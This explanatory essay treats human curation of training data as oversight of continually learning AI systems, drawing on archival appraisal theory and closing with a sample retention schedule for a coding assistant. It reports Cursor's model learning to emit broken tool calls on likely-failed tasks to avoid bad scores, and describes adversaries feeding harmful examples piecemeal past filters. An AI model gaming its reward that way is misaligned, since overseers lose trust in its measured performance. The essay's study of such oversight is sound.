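# Human curation of training data as oversight of continually learning AI systems

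## What does it mean to curate the data of a model that keeps learning?

Curating an AI model's data means deciding what the model learns from, what its developers keep for later training, and what they remove. Most developers make these decisions before release. But a growing number of AI systems continue to learn afterwards, from new documents or their users' reactions, so a person or a piece of software has to continue making the decisions. Human curation as a form of oversight would give that job to people. Oversight means that people can see what a system is doing or becoming, and can correct it in time. Alignment is how well an AI system's goals and behaviour match what the people responsible for it intend.

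### Train, freeze, test, release

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training runs text through the function, measures the error in its output, and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. After enough rounds, the weights hold grammar, facts and habits of reasoning, but not in a form that a person could look up. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and can return to one if they dislike the effect of later training.

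Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes the standard training pipeline as pretraining on internet-scale text, sometimes a middle stage, then post-training to get desirable behaviour. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more common. Elon Musk described the same order for Grok 4.8, a model from his company xAI, with a limited release to follow reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). The team also did ordinary data curation by revising its dataset for supervised fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

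The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once developers freeze the weights, the model does not learn from its conversations. Evaluators therefore test the same model that people use, and their results stay valid until the next version.

The Initiative then imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights are not frozen but change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. After six months it is a different model from the one that passed its tests. This is continual learning, which means using new data to change a model, or the memory it relies on, after release. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello et al., 2025) repeats a common scholarly definition, under which a model learns from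 a continuous stream of data and adapts while preserving what it has already learned. Preserving earlier learning is the hard part, because new training tends to overwrite old abilities. In practice, a data stream is a continuing supply of training data from one kind of source, such as user ratings or the work logs of AI agents.

Authors disagree about how much the term covers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses it only for changes to a model's weights. Gradient Flow's newsletter survey of more than 20 startups in the field, *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, also counts stored memories and instructions that an agent revises for itself. The wider sense works better for questions of curation, since someone also has to decide what goes into a memory file.

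### Four ways a released system changes

The most familiar way for a model to keep learning is periodic retraining. Developers gather new data, train a new version, test it and swap it in. The model is still frozen between updates, but for shorter periods. For example, the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) listed five new models that Anthropic and OpenAI released within weeks of each other in September 2026. A person can in principle inspect the whole dataset before training and a fixed checkpoint after it, with some time in between.

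Continued training starts with an existing model and adds text that it lacks. The legal and news publisher Thomson Reuters did this with its own archive. Staff had to find the content, check the rights, select it for its measured effect on the model, clean it and remove duplicates. Finally, they set the mixture, meaning the proportions of each kind of text used in training, which Thomson Reuters (2026) calls the place "where the most consequential decisions are made". The company had by then used less than a tenth of its content. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports a chosen set of 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from a candidate pool of 19 trillion, or about one per cent.

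Thomson Reuters calls the method continual learning in its technical report, although the data is a large, prepared collection, not a live stream. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that the resulting model handles 5 to 10 per cent of the computation in CoCounsel, the company's AI product for legal work, and describes related efforts at Cisco, ByteDance and Reddit. People can inspect the collection, its sources and its proportions, and it doesn't change while they do so. But they can't read all of it, because one person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than a thousand years to finish 200 billion tokens.

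Reinforcement learning from users replaces the prepared dataset with people's reactions, which are plentiful. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) points out that recommendation systems already observe engagement and coding assistants measure how often users accept a suggestion. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, used such reactions to produce new checkpoints of its Composer model as often as every five hours. A person could inspect the logs, the rule that converts reactions into scores, and each checkpoint's test results, but these would not necessarily show what a given batch of reactions taught the model.

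There is less evidence of commercial use here. Cursor's account dates from March 2026. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, reports that by December SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build and rebuilt its agent architecture. The cycle may therefore no longer run in the same form. ZenML, which collects case studies, describes a loop at the e-commerce company Shopify that uses experience from live use to update the weights of an agent that writes database queries. Personal assistants that learn this way are still at the research stage. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026), published in November, presents a method that converts a day's interactions into weight changes while the user is away, but tests it on one synthetic user over four days.

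With written memory, a system stores notes about a user or a task and supplies them to the model in later sessions, without changing the model's weights. This is the kind of continual learning that most people have encountered. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a memory for OpenAI's chatbot that revises its entries over time. OpenAI offered it first to paying users in the United States, with free users to follow. Gradient Flow notes that systems can already revise their memories and instructions with a person still approving the changes. It predicts that many teams will adopt this comparatively cheap, reversible kind of learning, with routine changes to weights being the harder step.

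Product descriptions often leave unclear whether a system saves notes or updates its weights. In December 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promised personal agents that "learn what matters to you", which could equally describe either one. AI Engineer's guide for practitioners has a useful question to ask of any such claim, "what state was allowed to change?"

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes two properties of updates that matter for oversight. An update is legible, rather than opaque, if a person can read what the system learned from it. Updates are bounded if they can move the system only a limited distance from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. Both are matters of degree. Notes in plain language are usually legible, and developers can delete them to restore the tested model. Weight changes from user reactions are opaque,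 and they can accumulate indefinitely unless developers set a limit. Testing each checkpoint against the previous one would not necessarily limit the total change, because many losses too small to fail a test could add up.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a mixed design that extracts lessons from use as text, then trains them into the weights. A curator could read the lessons before training, which updating the weights directly from use does not allow.

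### From a user's reaction to a changed model

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a login page, dislikes the result, deletes it and types an irritated reply. The stages below follow the process that Jackson and colleagues describe at Cursor. The human decisions are ones that a company could add to these stages.

Software on the programmer's computer first records the deletion and the reply. Someone has already decided which events it captures, and could also exclude some customers or kinds of work entirely. Rejecting data here is cleanest, because nothing downstream ever depends on it. Once the record reaches the company's servers, a reviewer or a filter (a rule or classifier that accepts or rejects data automatically) can still drop it, for example because it contains a password.

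Next the company converts the record into a reward signal. The deletion might mean that the code was bad, or that the programmer changed her mind about the page. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats interpreting feedback as a problem in its own right, because a single reply may imply several changes, each suited to different tasks, or may give no reliable ground for a lasting change. People choose the scoring rule and can exclude reactions too ambiguous to score, and these decisions are also curation, though they look like engineering.

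Next comes the decision whether to let a batch or stream into training, called the entry decision. Cursor's process gathers billions of tokens per cycle, so nobody is going to consider one deleted login page. A person could, however, admit or refuse a whole class of material, such as all reactions from a newly added group of users. Once the training software has computed new weights, nobody can deal with the record separately, because its influence is spread across the model and mixed with that of every other record in the batch.

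The new checkpoint goes through tests before release. Staff can only accept or reject it as a whole, so they can't approve the checkpoint and refuse the lesson from the login page. If trouble appears after release, they can restore an earlier checkpoint, but this removes all the lessons learned since then, good and bad. The original record is still in storage, and someone has to decide whether to keep it for investigation or later training, or to delete it, though deleting it doesn't change the weights.

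The route through written memory is shorter. The irritated reply becomes a note that the programmer wants small edits, and she or an administrator can correct or erase the note. But removal has to reach every copy. Citing OpenAI's help pages, Rojas (2026) reports in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* that a memory summary can remain for 30 days after the conversation behind it is deleted.

### Why the data, and why the order matters

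The first reason to put people at these points is that they can read text but not weights. They can delete a stored document that causes harm. Once training has worked the same harmful pattern into the weights, removing it means altering the model's parameters without damaging the rest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to brain surgery and says that nobody knows how to do it reliably. Data also comes first, so refusing it at the entry decision prevents an effect that later stages could only try to detect. Developers already rely on this before release. As *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes, they can remove or modify training environments that reward bad behaviour. They can also make sure that enough of the mixture teaches good behaviour.

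The asymmetry is weaker than it first appears, partly because some of the text can't be inspected. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits users can't see everything in the profile ChatGPT keeps of them. Reading a text also isn't enough to predict what training on it will do. Chan quotes a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety behaviour. The argument also depends on the current state of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. The Oxford authors favour checking after every update that the mechanisms behind a model's refusals are still intact. If researchers could do this, data would lose some of its special standing, but the authors concede that the tools don't exist yet.

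Continual learning further weakens the argument because it removes what *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the last-mover advantage of safety work. When a model stops learning before release, safety training and testing come last, so no later learning can undo the training or make the tests outdated. The Oxford paper gives the example of CodeBot, a model that learns from user satisfaction. Users push back when it refuses a request, many of them with legitimate reasons, and it gradually refuses less. The original test of its refusals then no longer describes its behavior, even though nobody attacked it.

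Continued learning can also undo curation done before release. A developer may filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, but the model may later learn it from users. Filtering incoming data would help, but an adversary can submit harmful examples one at a time, hiding a pattern that a check of the complete dataset might have caught.

Safety work could again come last if developers repeated it at every update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a little character training (training in the values and manner the developer wants) before each redeployment, and a rule that the model learns nothing from an output until a monitor has approved it. That rule is also a way of deciding what data enters training. Repeating the full tests is harder. Chan judges current evaluations too expensive to run continually, and warns that a model repeatedly given the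 same tests may adapt to them.

Continual learning can also leave little time for curation. At Cursor, collection, scoring, training and testing took about five hours in total, and anyone choosing which data to include would have had to do so within that time. They would have had to judge whole streams of data by what they knew of where the data came from and why it existed, because there would not have been time to review each record.

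## How do archivists decide what to keep and what to destroy?

Archivists have faced a similar constraint for about a century, because governments produce more records than anyone can read. They often decide whether to keep or destroy whole groups of files based on what they know about the office that made them. They call this appraisal, which means deciding whether records have lasting value, and for how long. The main theories of appraisal differ on who should decide and on what basis, and each developed partly in response to problems with an earlier one.

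### Should archivists choose at all?

Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist, thought archivists should not make this decision. He published his manual of archive administration in 1922, after the First World War, whose records were estimated to equal in bulk everything then in the Public Record Office, Britain's national archive. *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) shows that he was aware of the huge volume of modern records, though later writers often described him as unaware of it.

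Jenkinson objected that selection by archivists would weaken records as evidence. An office keeps a letter because it needs the letter for its own business, with no thought of future historians, and he held that this makes records impartial. If an archivist picks out papers for historians, the collection begins to reflect the archivist's idea of history. Jenkinson also doubted that even a learned archivist could foresee what later researchers would want. He therefore left destruction to the office that had created the records, so long as it considered only its practical needs. But officials have their own reasons for getting rid of paper, and Jenkinson saw that they might destroy too much or too little.

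Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, gave archivists the choice of what to keep. Tschan cites an estimate that the US federal government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in all its earlier history. Schellenberg thought that no government could afford to house so many records and that no scholar could find a way through them. He defined archives as records that someone has judged worthy of permanent preservation. Jenkinson called Schellenberg's ideas on selection "dangerous".

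*The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (Schellenberg, 1956) distinguishes the value that records have for the office that made them from their value to anyone else, and divides the second into evidential and informational value. Records have evidential value if they show how an agency was organised and what it did. Schellenberg argued that an accountable government should keep some minimum of this evidence even if nobody can foresee a use for it. Records have informational value if they tell us about the people, places and conditions that the agency dealt with. Passenger lists, for example, reveal a great deal about migration but little about the office that compiled them.

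*Informational Values* (Schellenberg, 1956) gives archivists three tests for judging the informational value of records. To test uniqueness, they check whether the same information exists elsewhere in as full and usable a form. To test form, they consider how concentrated the information is and whether outsiders could use the records without expensive equipment. They judge importance last because they can settle the first two tests from facts they can check, whereas nobody can be certain what will matter, or to whom.

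He applies the tests to the US census. Published statistics already contain most of what a scholar needs from a census, so an archivist might reasonably consider destroying the original forms. But a historian tracing the settlement of a nationality group may be able to identify its members only by their names, which requires the original forms. The forms also hold many facts about each person in a small space. The National Archives kept those from 1790 to 1880.

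The test of importance is a problem because it requires archivists to predict demand, which Jenkinson had said nobody could do. Schellenberg told them to serve the government's needs first and then those of scholars, with priority for historians and social scientists, and to keep nothing for very unlikely users. He acknowledged that an archivist will obviously keep the records of notable people from the past but cannot know which of the millions of people now on file will become notable. In his conclusions, he conceded that archivists could never reduce their standards to exact rules and should not regard those standards as final.

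### Whose idea of importance?

Hans Booms, an archivist at the West German Federal Archives and later its president, argued in *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage* (1972) that archivists assign value to records rather than find it in them. German archivists had relied on intuition, then tried to predict what researchers would need, then ranked records by the position of the office that made them. Booms thought that their intuition had absorbed the values of their own society, usually without their noticing. Ranking by position avoided the question of which records were valuable, since a high office may produce trivial files.

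Booms proposed judging records by what people thought important when the records were made. Archivists would study the published opinion of a period and list the events and developments that had mattered to contemporaries. They would drop those that had proved inconsequential, then look for the records that best documented the rest. He called the list a documentation plan, and wanted an advisory board to review it and the archive to publish it. He reasoned that archivists can't step outside the values of their own time, but can at least check their judgement against another period's. The plan achieves this only in part, because archivists still apply their own period's values when they decide which events proved inconsequential.

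Booms admitted in *Uberlieferungsbildung* in 1991 that nobody in western Europe had ever used the plan. Archivists in communist East Germany, who had attacked him in print for years, had quietly drafted their own version, finished it in 1984 and classified it. They told him that they had not appraised a single file with it because it was too abstract. A worse fault was that the plan drew on published opinion, and East German newspapers printed little beyond what the ruling party ordered. It therefore described a triumphant socialist society while the economy was heading for ruin. Booms had assumed in 1972 that people could express their opinions freely, and where they can't, his standard measures propaganda.

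By 1991 Booms wanted something simpler, a chronicle of the events and controversies of the period, followed by a study of which office had done what. He now called provenance (the origin and history of records) the foundation of appraisal. He presented the new position as a clarification, but it looks more like a change of mind, since in 1972 he had told archivists to judge content regardless of provenance.

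Helen Samuels, the archivist of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in *Who Controls the Past* (1986) that understanding one institution well is not enough, because much of what matters happens between institutions. Her example was the American moon landing. President Kennedy committed the country to it, NASA coordinated the work, an MIT laboratory built the guidance system, and scientists and engineers at many universities and companies solved particular problems. No single archive holds the full record of the moon landing, and an archivist at any of these places might destroy something that the others lack.

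Samuels proposed the documentation strategy, in which archivists, users and the people who create records decide together how to document a continuing subject. Each institution would first keep the core records it needs. The partners would then agree on who keeps what else, and could also influence which records people create. Booms objected that documents collected around a subject can only be used to answer the questions they were collected for. This is a fair objection to subject collections generally, but it is weaker against Samuels, who thought that gathering the moon records in one place would be artificial and wanted them to stay with the institutions that made them. The bigger problem is that somebody has to choose the subjects, which Samuels herself called a political question as well as an intellectual one.

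Terry Cook, at the National Archives of Canada, developed macroappraisal, the approach that requires the least reading. Archivists judge the activity that produces records before, or instead of, judging the records themselves. Roberts, in *One Size Fits All*, traces the adoption of macroappraisal in 1991 partly to a practical emergency. A 1987 law had doubled the number of agencies that needed the National Archivist's permission to destroy records, and the archive had received very few new resources to deal with them.

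The Canadian archivists first ranked agencies by criteria such as size, budget, variety of functions and influence on society. Within each agency they identified the most important programmes, especially those where citizens dealt directly with the state, and negotiated a multi-year plan for the agency's records. They turned to the records themselves only after that, starting with policy files, then general operations, then individual cases. By that stage an archivist may know that policy files and statistical reports already document a programme well enough, and can have a million case files destroyed without opening them.

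In 1972, Booms objected to judging records by the function of the office that created them, because that function does not show which files have contents that matter. Cook answered that the ranking only sets the order of work, and that value comes from a theory of how citizens, institutions and their functions interact. But that theory also needs a starting point. Roberts considers it a matter of faith to choose society as the source of value, and says that nobody can prove a theory of appraisal true.

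After apartheid, South African archivists reviewed their methods and found choosing records to suit users' needs unacceptable, because in practice the users had been Afrikaner historians and the old establishment. Their review committee recommended macroappraisal in 1996.

### A retention schedule, line by line

Whatever theory archivists hold, they apply it to most records through a retention schedule, an approved list that sets how long to keep each kind of record and what to do with it afterwards. For example, US federal agencies use item 010 of the National Archives' General Records Schedule 1.1 for ordinary financial records.

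The entry begins with the record series, a group of records that come from the same activity. This series contains the official records of buying goods and services, paying bills, collecting debts and accounting. An archivist has judged the whole series in advance, so a clerk with an invoice only has to recognise that it belongs there. Spare copies fall under a separate item, and staff can destroy those as soon as they no longer need them.

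The next element is the event that starts the retention period, which for this series is final payment or cancellation. The agency must keep the records for six years after that event and may keep them longer if its business requires it. A contract can run for years, so if the period started from the date on each document, staff might destroy the original agreement while the agency was still paying under it.

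The disposition, or what happens at the end of the period, is destruction. For a permanent series, the schedule would instead give a time for transfer to the National Archives. The reference number on the last line, DAA-GRS-2013-0003-0001, identifies the legal authority for the disposition. That authority comes from the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, and federal agencies may not destroy records without it.

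Outside approval addresses the weakness in Jenkinson's scheme by preventing the people with most to hide from deciding alone. Booms learned over his career to distrust officials' advice about their own records, because some would have liked to destroy everything they had been involved in and many others wanted to keep it all. Outside approval doesn't guarantee a careful appraisal, however, as the dispute over the FBI's files later showed.

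Suppose an agency makes its last payment to a furniture supplier in March 2020, and its schedule lets staff destroy the file six years later, in March 2026. If the supplier sues in 2025, the agency's lawyers issue a legal hold, an instruction to preserve everything that might serve as evidence. Staff must then keep the relevant records, whatever the schedule allows, but they continue to shred unrelated invoices of the same age. The hold also has to reach everyone who might delete a copy, including whoever runs the software that deletes old files automatically. Once the lawyers lift the hold, the schedule applies again. If the six years have passed, staff can destroy the file immediately, because nobody has decided in the meantime that it has lasting value.

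Archivists keep very little. The US National Archives says it permanently keeps 1 to 3 per cent of the material that the federal government creates. Booms quoted a 1971 rule of thumb from an East German archivist, who put the share for state offices at about one per cent. Most government records are as routine as the furniture invoice, which helps explain these low figures. Booms reported that his own archive rejected about 60 per cent of the files of German ministries, mainly by keeping the files of the office with primary responsibility and destroying those of offices that had only cooperated. He thought it should reject another 25 per cent.

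### What a sample can preserve

Case files are particularly hard to deal with. Each one follows a single person or matter, such as a pension claim or a lawsuit, and a modern government opens tens of millions of them a year. Most are dull, but together they may be the only record of how ordinary people fared. In *Many are called, but few are chosen* (1991), Cook advised archivists to destroy most series of paper records completely and to keep a few whole, including registers of births and deaths, land records and the census. He recommended keeping part of some of the other series, and compared ways of choosing which part to keep.

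In random sampling, every file has the same chance of selection. If a series has 700,000 files and the archivist wants 1,400, she draws a random number between 1 and 500, perhaps 376, and takes that file and every 500th file after it. A larger series does not need a larger sample. When researchers use a simple random sample of *n* files to estimate the share of all cases that had some feature, their estimate will be within about 1/√*n* of the true share 95 per cent of the time. For 1,400 files, this is less than three percentage points, whether the series holds 100,000 files or 50 million. Cook therefore set 1,400 as the usual limit and thought the traditional five or ten per cent sample meaningless.

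A random sample preserves the proportions of the whole collection but loses most individual files. In the example, the one file that changed the law has a 1 in 500 chance of survival. Researchers also can't follow a person over time, because someone with a file in each of two years has only a 1 in 250,000 chance of being in both years' samples if each is drawn separately at that rate. Small groups can also nearly disappear. Cook's remedy is to sample them again separately. For a national investment programme with few Aboriginal participants, he suggested adding 100 or 200 of their files to a general sample of 1,400 so that researchers could compare the two groups.

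The method works best on a series that has closed. Cook imagined an archive that takes 1,400 files from a growing series on three occasions, when it holds 140,000, then 280,000, then 1.4 million. Each sample is valid on its own, but a file's chance of selection falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 and then to 1 in 1,000. If someone merges the samples into a set of 4,200, the early files will be heavily overrepresented. Researchers can correct for this with weights, but only if the archive has kept the samples apart and recorded how it drew each one. Anyone who samples a continuing supply of data will face the same problem.

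Convenient substitutes for random sampling tend to fail. In the 1980s the Canadian archive kept files on people whose surnames began with F, after research had suggested that they were a fair cross-section of the population. But the research reflected the population of the 1950s to the 1970s, and the proportions were wrong for most regional programmes. Few East Indian surnames begin with F, and no Korean ones do, while a new way of writing Chinese names in Roman letters changed Fong to Hong. The archive abandoned the method. In 1991 Booms was still describing a similar one, choosing health-insurance files that began with "La" every five years, which is open to the same objection.

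In exemplary selection, the archivist chooses a group of files by some plain fact, without claiming that the group represents the whole. The group might be the files of all the women prisoners, or every file that contains a notice of appeal. A clerk can pull these files easily, and if the group is complete, researchers can do sound statistics on it, though they cannot draw statistical conclusions from it about everyone else. Cook suggested this method where sampling was impractical. For instance, keeping all the files of 45 representative employment offices would be better than attempting a separate sample in each of a thousand.

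In exceptional selection, archivists look for individual cases that set a precedent, went through long litigation or attracted press coverage. Many historians want these cases most, but the files give a false picture of the typical case and are hard to find among millions. One solution is to rely on sorting the institution has already done. Canada's pension appeal board had accumulated about 4,000 disputed cases in twenty years, out of many millions of pension files, and archivists could take those.

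Another approach is to look for thick files, since controversy generates correspondence. Archivists at the US National Archives tested this on the Justice Department's litigation files. They gave a high or medium value to 24.4 per cent of the files that ran to several sections, compared with 0.4 per cent of files in an ordinary sample. But thickness is only a clue, since they found no archival value in 39.2 per cent of the thick files, and Cook pointed out that someone who repays a loan monthly for thirty years will produce a file of 360 receipts.

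Archivists can combine the methods as long as they draw the random sample first. If an exceptional case falls into the sample, it has to stay there, with a cross-reference, because removing it would bias the sample.

### Judging the same records again

Archivists use schedules or samples to decide what to accept, but opinions about what is worth keeping change afterwards. In 1981 Leonard Rapport, of the US National Archives, argued that public archives held many records that they would refuse if offered them today. The public pays for the shelves and staff, so he saw no reason to keep such records just because an archive had once accepted them. He argued for reappraisal, in which archivists periodically judge their holdings by current standards and remove the records that fail.

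Karen Benedict, another American archivist, replied in 1984 that routine reappraisal lets current taste decide what archives keep. A series of records that nobody consults in one decade may be essential in the next, and the archivists who would now discard it can predict its future use no better than those who accepted it.

Booms reports that an archivist from Dresden told a conference in March 1991 that her sense of what was important had changed in the year and a half since communism collapsed. She no longer valued many of the records she would once have kept, and she now valued many she would once have discarded. Rapport could have cited this as proof that old decisions need review. But it also shows how quickly a reviewer's standards can change, and any files discarded in a review would be gone when they changed again. An archive that keeps a record by mistake can still discard it after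 some years of unnecessary storage, while a mistaken destruction is usually final. That seems a good reason to require stronger grounds for removing records than for leaving them alone, though it doesn't justify keeping everything forever.

None of these writers found a way to avoid selection. Jenkinson thought an archivist could not choose without personal bias, so he moved the choice to another office. Schellenberg, Booms, Samuels and Cook accepted that archivists would have to choose anyway, and their methods depend on somebody's view of what matters.

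Archivists therefore have a duty to document their choices. Cook required archives to tell researchers how large the original series was, how and why the archivist chose the surviving files, and whether they are a statistically valid sample. Booms wanted the chronicle behind an appraisal printed in the guides that researchers use. He also wanted archives to preserve the East German documentation plans alongside the files, so that historians could compare what the state had wanted remembered with what its records contained.

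## How would an archival scheme work on a model's training data?

Researchers have already applied archival ideas to AI training data. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, complained that builders of language and image datasets often took whatever was easy to find online and cared mainly about size. They called this laissez-faire collection. At the other end of their scale they put curatorial archives, which first decide what they exist to document and then turn away whatever doesn't fit. (Archives also borrow from AI, and *AI in Archival Science* (2024) reviews projects that use machine learning to appraise records.)

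### From the archive to the dataset

Jo and Gebru took their example of careful review from the Hoover Archives at Stanford, which collects material on twentieth-century wars and revolutions. A committee writes a mission statement that sets the topics of concern, then a more specific policy on what to collect, what to leave alone and where to search. Professional curators then appraise each collection on offer by asking whether it fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic and how valuable it might be to later generations. Finally, staff process the folders or single documents, and may still discard some as private or irrelevant.

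People read individual documents only at the last of these four levels. A mission statement takes the same effort whether it covers a thousand documents or a billion, so the upper levels have the best chance of working on a model that updates every few hours. Jo and Gebru also wanted developers to record each decision, as archivists do, including decisions to leave something out.

Jo and Gebru tried the approach on WebText, the dataset behind OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. OpenAI had collected about eight million documents by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes, then removing Wikipedia pages and anything from a list of blocked forums. WebText had no mission statement, so Jo and Gebru drafted one that described it as material for research and not for commercial use. They drafted another for a companion dataset of American English from people who seldom write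 online. To gather this material, a project might send staff or recording kits to rural areas and immigrant neighbourhoods.

They acknowledged that full-time staff and careful documentation cost a lot at this scale, and that companies collect data for profit while archives exist to preserve heritage. They also conceded that selective collection gives power to whoever selects, but answered that having several layers of reviewers spreads this power more widely than having one engineer compile the dataset.

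*An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) argues that pretraining datasets already function as informal archives. They collect varied cultural material and affect what people can later learn from it, but unlike most archives, they usually come with little information about where the material came from. On this view, engineers who filter a dataset are already doing what archivists call appraisal.

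Comparing training data with archives exposes choices that developers tend to treat as technical. Desai and colleagues compared how the builders of four datasets handled offensive language. OpenAI used its list of blocked forums for WebText. The makers of The Pile mostly documented such language and left it in. A third group removed documents with a high proportion of flagged words, and a fourth built separate filters for each source. None of these approaches is neutral, and filters for "quality" can exclude some groups' writing more than others'. Desai and colleagues suggest that affected people could help set the criteria, which software would then apply at scale.

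Archival scholars also object to how AI developers use the word provenance. Developers often treat it as a legal matter and trace data to a rights holder so that they can license it or defend a lawsuit. Archivists want to know under what circumstances people made a record, which other records it belongs with, and who has handled it since. For example, a coding assistant's terms of service may establish beyond doubt that the company can train on user ratings. To predict what a model will learn from those ratings, it helps to know whether users clicked "accept" because the code was good or just to dismiss the prompt, and the terms of service don't include that information.

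Some archival ideas have already become ordinary practice in AI. University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026) describes work by Frances Corry that traces the influence of archival theory on datasheets, the standard forms researchers use to describe a dataset's origin and contents. A datasheet helps only if someone fills it in at the right time, because it can be extremely difficult to work out afterwards whether people consented to the use of their data, as Tonkin and Tourte warn in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*.

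### Fitting the tools to a model that keeps learning

These writers mostly discuss datasets assembled once. Jo and Gebru's draft statement for WebText allowed for new pages, but they did not work out how to oversee a model that changed along with its data. The extension to continual learning below is therefore an inference from their work.

The nearest archival precedent is the web archive, whose material changes while archivists collect it. For *Legibility Machines*, Summers (2020) interviewed web archivists and spent a year observing a large federally funded archive. He found that appraisal decisions there recur and change over time, and he argued that a record's value depends on how people use it. Both points fit a continually learning model better than the older view of appraisal, in which an archivist judges a closed series of records once.

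An archivist's basic unit is the record series, a set of records produced by one activity. The equivalent in training data is the data stream, and a change in the activity that produces the data can mark where one stream ends and another begins. Suppose a company redesigns its coding assistant so that closing a window counts as accepting the code. The ratings arrive in the same format as before, but they come from a different activity and no longer mean the same thing. A curator should treat them as a new stream and decide again whether to admit them.

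For training data, macroappraisal means judging the environment and incentives that generate the data. The curator asks who uses the product, which events the software records and what the scoring rule rewards. Cursor's experience shows why this can reveal more than reading records. Its Composer model reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, some of which were invalid. Cursor at first discarded the examples with invalid calls, so they never received a bad score, and the model learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and scoring them as failures.

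A reviewer who read the discarded examples would have found only useless records, and might well have approved of discarding them. The fault was in the rule, and someone who asked what the model could gain from a broken call would have been more likely to find it, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

The retention schedule becomes a set of standing rules for each stream. According to the National Archives' *Federal Records Management*, schedules usually cover records that an agency creates on an ongoing basis, so they authorise decisions about records that don't exist yet. A five-hour training cycle needs the same advance approval. A person approves the rules for a stream, software applies them to each batch, and the person returns for a review when an agreed event occurs.

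Governments have begun to write retention schedules for AI data, to keep agencies accountable rather than to steer what models learn. A detailed example is the New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services' *Guidelines for Developing Retention and Disposition Policies for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Systems* (2025). The guidelines suggest that agencies judge the value of records mainly by how much a system affects people. In the sample schedule, an agency keeps the source data of a high-impact system, such as one that decides on benefits, for seven years after retiring or replacing the system. For a moderate-impact system, the period is one year. The agency also keeps a file of every data source it adds, deletes or substitutes.

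That starting event doesn't suit a model that learns continually, because the company may never retire the system and the seven years might never begin. Counting from when a particular checkpoint leaves service doesn't solve the problem either, because the next checkpoint inherits its weights, which still carry some influence from the same data. A company would do better to count from the day a batch entered training, even though the data will still influence the model after it is deleted.

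The US National Archives advises that copies of agency records used for training are probably federal records themselves, in a memorandum that GovExec's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates to 21 August. But the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* also explains that the government-wide records schedules do not yet cover data that an agency manages solely to train AI, so an agency that wants to destroy such records has to propose its own schedule.

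Written memory also needs standing rules, but often lacks them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most memory systems use a fixed procedure to extract what they store and don't treat the choice as something to govern. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) proposes software that would let an organisation specify who may create, approve, edit, expire or delete each memory. Most of these rules resemble entries in an archival schedule.

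The equivalent of a legal hold is a freeze on data and checkpoints after something goes wrong. The company suspends deletion of the suspect batches, the checkpoints from before and after them, and the version of the scoring rule in force at the time. It should also freeze the rejected data, since at Cursor the rejected examples contained the clue. An ordinary office can continue business during a hold, but if a model keeps learning during an investigation, the fault may grow, so the company also has to decide whether to stop the updates. A freeze can also conflict with privacy law. Tonkin and Tourte note that Europeans have a right to ask for their personal data to be erased, and a lawyer would have to settle which duty prevails.

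Reappraisal means periodically reviewing stored data, especially data the company keeps for replay (mixing older data into new training so that a model doesn't lose what it learned). Such data can become harmful without changing. For example, a sample program that showed good practice last year may teach an insecure method once somebody discovers a flaw in the library it uses.

Digital storage also gives reviewers an option between keeping and destroying. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a memory system that scores each item and admits it to the active store if the score reaches a threshold. The system moves everything else to an archive, from which items can return if circumstances change. Staff can also consult the archive to see what the threshold has excluded. Paper archives can rarely keep what they reject, because a rejected file takes up as much shelf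 space as an accepted one.

### A schedule for a coding assistant

The following schedule is for a hypothetical company whose coding assistant updates four times a day from four streams of training data. The periods and thresholds are invented, and a real company would have to set its own.

| Stream | Entry test | Approver | Retention period | Review trigger | Removal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
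| User ratings: code that users accept, delete or correct | Comes from an approved product version; no account supplies more than 1% of a batch | Data curator, once per product version | One day for training; one year for investigation | Change to the interface or scoring rule; acceptance rate moves five points in a day | Close the stream; restore the last checkpoint from before the change |
| Conversations | User has agreed; filter finds no passwords or personal details | Privacy officer and data curator, once per customer group | 30 days; a random 1,400 each month for one year | New customer group; complaint; filter errors in the monthly sample | Delete every stored copy; list the checkpoints that learned from it |
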